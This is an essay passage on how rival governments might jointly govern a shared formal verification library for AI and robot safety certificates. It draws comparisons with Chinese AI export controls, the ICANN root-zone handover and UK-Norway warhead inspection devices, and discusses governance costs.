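China's draft AI export controls, published on 16 October 2026, are almost as generous to open-source work. The draft adds 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. According to the commerce ministry's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026), the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. A first release of restricted AI technology would still count as an export, but the exporter would get a licence almost automatically. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, lists work on international standards and joint research abroad among the other activities that would qualify.

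Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. The ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes an account linked to state television as saying that AI companies can carry on "as usual".

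A definition of stopping distance is unlikely to appear on either country's export-control list. The controls become a problem for work closer to security. China's draft would restrict AI-assisted methods of finding software vulnerabilities, which might include an AI tool that looks for soundness bugs. The draft would also ban exports of the core technology of AI agents that serve national defence or key information infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). A Chinese company might then be free to publish its definition of a power outage but not to show a foreign reviewer the agent it had certified against that definition.

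Both governments currently allow a shared library. Either could change its rules next year, and the library's foundation would have no say.

### The internet's naming functions

A government can also give up formal power over something the whole world uses, as the United States did with the internet's root zone. The root zone is the master list of top-level domains, such as .com and .uk, and of the computers that answer queries for each one. ICANN, a California nonprofit, coordinated the list under a contract with the US Commerce Department. The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* says the contract arguably gave the United States more influence over the naming system than any other government had, although American officials described their government's role as largely symbolic.

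In March 2014 the department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, announced that it intended to hand over this role, but not to governments or an intergovernmental organisation. Critics in Congress still called the transfer a giveaway that could help authoritarian governments seize control, and four American states sued to stop it. A federal court in Texas refused to block the transfer, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016 (Strickling, 2016, *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract*).

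An ICANN affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers took over the work, according to Digital Watch's *IANA stewardship transition* (2016). Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone file, now does so under a contract with ICANN, as NTIA reported that autumn. The handover had been under way since 1998, according to ICANN (2016).

The US government no longer has its contract with ICANN, but it still has jurisdiction over ICANN, its affiliate and Verisign, which are all American organisations and must comply with American sanctions. In 2018 a working group on ICANN's accountability recommended that ICANN seek a general licence from the Treasury, so that it could serve people in countries under sanctions without asking permission each time.

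ICANN's independence faced a harder test on 28 February 2022, when Ukraine's government asked it to revoke Russia's domain, .ru. ICANN refused on 2 March, saying its job was to keep the internet working. The refusal is good evidence that a steward based in the United States can stay neutral in a war where the US government supports one side. It is weaker evidence of what ICANN could do if that government ordered it to act, because the government gave no such order.

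A government that had paid for a verification library could copy the American handover by transferring the name and giving up its right to appoint people. Other states would still have to consider what its courts and treasury could do afterwards.

### A measuring device that both sides trust

Nuclear disarmament offers a closer parallel to rivals who must rely on the same tool. When one state sends inspectors to verify that another is dismantling a warhead, they need to measure the warhead's radiation to confirm that it is real. The full measurement could reveal how to build one, so an information barrier compares the data with criteria that both sides agreed beforehand and displays only pass or fail. The UK government notes that both parties need complete confidence in the device. The host state fears that it will leak secrets, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show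 a pass.

Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began to work on such a device in 2007. Hoibraten (2011) describes a battery-powered system that the two countries designed together to be as simple as possible, using cheap commercial parts. They then built two prototypes from the same design, one in each country. In June 2009 they tested both at a mock dismantlement site in Norway. Norway played the nuclear state and Britain the inspector, according to the UK government (2010).

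The work continued until at least 2015. According to *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research*, the later version checked the ratio between quantities of material, in practice two forms of plutonium. The partners also ran inspection exercises with university participants from several countries, including Russia and the United States. Chambers (2020) lists two larger groups that formed in 2015. One added the United States and Sweden to the original pair, and the other included more than 25 states.

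Later researchers looked for hardware that would be easier to trust. *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), by Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, describes an information barrier built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, so experts can compare a chip with its known design. Its makers could hardly have hidden a way to subvert warhead inspections, because they produced the chip decades before anyone thought of using it for them.

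Inspectors can also choose their equipment at random. Suppose the host supplies ten identical devices. The inspectors pick five to take home and dismantle, then use one of the others. They can't take home the one they use, because it may contain secrets. If the host has rigged one device, the inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of finding it and a 10 per cent chance of using it. If the host has rigged five, the chance that the inspectors dismantle none of them is 1 in 252.

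Governments could apply much of this to the kernel. They could agree on a written standard, and each could build its own kernel to it, as Britain and Norway built their own prototypes. Lean has no such standard, which would be a serious obstacle between rival states.

For the rest of a library, the comparison fails in several ways. Random selection is unnecessary, because each government can confirm that its complete copy is identical to everyone else's. More importantly, the two sides agree on what counts as a pass before they build a measuring device, whereas much of a library consists of such criteria. Two governments could trust every kernel and still disagree about whether a two-minute loss of power is an outage. The library also keeps changing, while an information barrier needs to do one job for years. Finally, Britain and Norway are allies who practised on a mock weapon, so their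 success is weak evidence of how the United States and China would manage.

The parallel with warhead inspections becomes useful again when the system under test is secret. A state might want to show a rival that its military AI system can't launch a weapon without human approval, without revealing how the system works. A computer in a guarded room could check the secret proof against a public specification and display only whether the kernel accepted it. The inspectors would have to trust that computer, just as they have to trust the radiation detector when they inspect a warhead. They would also have to know that the system described in the proof was the one in use. Chambers lists the same problem as one of the main challenges with warheads, where inspectors have to keep track of each weapon in a secure facility. The problem is harder with software, because somebody can replace a program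 in seconds after the inspectors leave.

### What rival governments would need

A government would want to check the whole library on its own computers, with a kernel written by its own experts. It would also need every old version and the tools to compile it. The Apache licence permits all this, but a state that waited until a crisis to copy the library might be denied access to the servers.

Each state would need to hear of soundness bugs as soon as any other did. If the host country's intelligence agency learned of one a week early, it could forge a certificate and persuade a rival that a dangerous system was safe. The library's steward could send every government the warning at the same hour. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, as AsiaOne reports, and they might be willing to use the channel for these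 warnings too. No steward could prevent an agency from finding a bug itself and keeping it secret, which is one more reason for each state to run several independent checkers.

Governments would also need to know what happens if sanctions exclude their experts. Suppose a committee has four members from each of three countries, and a disputed definition needs nine of the 12 votes. The four members from any one country can block it. If the host government's sanctions then remove one country's members and the charter requires three-quarters of those who remain, six votes are enough, and the other two countries can pass whatever they agree on. If the charter still requires nine votes, the eight remaining members cannot approve any disputed definition, even unanimously.

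Counting only the members entitled to vote is a sensible rule for recusal, but when sanctions exclude a country's members, it would reward the state that imposed the sanctions. A charter for rival states could instead let the excluded country name substitutes who can legally take part. Until they join, the charter could freeze only the disputed definitions and let repairs to the kernel continue.

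### Four arrangements and their costs

Suppose three states want to use one library that costs $10 million a year, and every employee costs $200,000 a year. The figures below are invented.

| Arrangement | First-year cost | What the extra money buys | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation with a neutral seat | $10.5 million | Lawyers and a second office | Servers and staff remain under other states' laws |
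| Treaty body | $16 million | A secretariat of 30 people | Slow to set up and easy to block |
| Mirrored copies with national checkers | $16 million | Ten reviewers in each state | States may approve different versions |
| National libraries with proved translations | $36 million | Two more libraries and the proofs that connect all three | Duplicated work |

The easiest measure is to give the library's steward a legal seat in a neutral country, as RISC-V's members requested and got for their own organisation. This would reassure companies that worry about future trade rules. It would do less to reassure a defence ministry, which would also ask where the build servers were and what citizenship the maintainers held.

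A treaty body would belong to its member states, and the treaty could exempt it from some of the host country's laws. The nearest existing proposal is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China put forward in 2025. 谢 and 黄 report that China would ease exports between the organization's members to help them build up their AI abilities, share technology and write rules together. That does not include running a verification library, and a rival might be reluctant to use one run by a body that China had founded. The United States showed similar reluctance when it ruled out an intergovernmental successor for the internet's naming functions. Treaty bodies also often decide by consensus, which would give every member a veto over a correction to the braking rate.

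With mirrored copies, the states would share one library, but each would keep a full copy, run its own kernel and publish a list of the versions it accepts. Nobody could cut a member off from what it already had. No government appears to have proposed this for a verification library, although the parts exist. Lean's developers already invite anyone to write a kernel, and Britain and Norway separately built the same device. The main expense would be paying experts to read the definitions. The states would also have to coordinate their approvals, because if each of the three independently approved 80 per cent of releases, all three would approve only 51 per cent.

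States that can't agree on definitions could write their own libraries and prove how they relate. Suppose country A has certified a robot, and country B wants to know whether the certificate is good enough for its own roads. Somebody first writes a function that converts situations described in one library into the terms of the other. Country A's certificate then has this form:

```
∀ w, A.Possible w → A.Safe w
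```

In words, in every situation that A's world model allows, the robot is safe by A's definition. Country B can accept it if somebody proves two more statements:

```
∀ w, B.Possible w → A.Possible w
∀ w, A.Safe w → B.Safe w
```

One proof confirms that A's model allows for everything B's does, and the other confirms that A's definition of safety is at least as strict as B's. Together with the certificate, they prove that the robot is safe by B's definition in every situation B considers possible. For example, if A's model covers braking rates from 4 to 8 m/s², B's covers only 6 to 8, and they define safety identically, then A's certificates are valid in B. B's certificates are not valid in A because nobody has shown how B's robots behave on the slipperiest roads in A's model.

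The cost in the table assumes 500 safety definitions and a week's work to connect each one between two libraries. At $4,000 a week, that is $2 million for each pair of libraries, or $6 million for the three pairs. Five states would form ten pairs. Some logicians support the technical idea, and researchers at the French institute Inria developed Dedukti, a common language for translating proofs from several proof assistants. No government appears to have adopted the political version, in which each state keeps its own definitions of safety.

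The last two arrangements work better together. The states could mirror the same kernel standard, ordinary mathematics and physics, and write separate versions of only the 500 definitions they dispute. This would cost about $22 million in the first year if writing the national versions took little of the reviewers' time. The states would also not have to negotiate definitions they already agree on, such as that of a sorted list.

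### Whether states would use it for security

A sceptic could say that none of this matters, because no serious government will rely on a shared library to protect itself. A rival's engineers may have written parts of it, and Dual_EC_DRBG shows that an intelligence agency can turn a public standard to its own use. Even if the library were sound, a defence ministry that contributed a detailed model of how drones jam radar would reveal what it was working on. The ministry would therefore keep its best models to itself, and the shared library would contain only models that nobody minded revealing.

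The history of encryption offers evidence both for and against the sceptic's view. The United States protects its secrets with AES, a cipher designed by two Belgians. NIST chose it in 2000 after a public competition in which cryptographers from many countries tried to break the candidates, and in 2003 the US government approved it for information classified up to top secret. The US could accept a foreign design because American experts could examine every part of it and had years to attack it. But Russia and China have their own national ciphers, even though their experts could examine AES just as closely.

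Governments can use private libraries to protect their own systems, and many probably will, but those libraries are useless for persuading anyone else. If China wants to convince the United States that an AI system has certain limits, the proof must rest on definitions that American experts have read and a kernel they trust, and the same is true in reverse. A state could keep its models of drones and radar secret and still share the few definitions that an agreement depends on, such as what counts as human approval. The shared library might be short enough for each side's experts to read every line.
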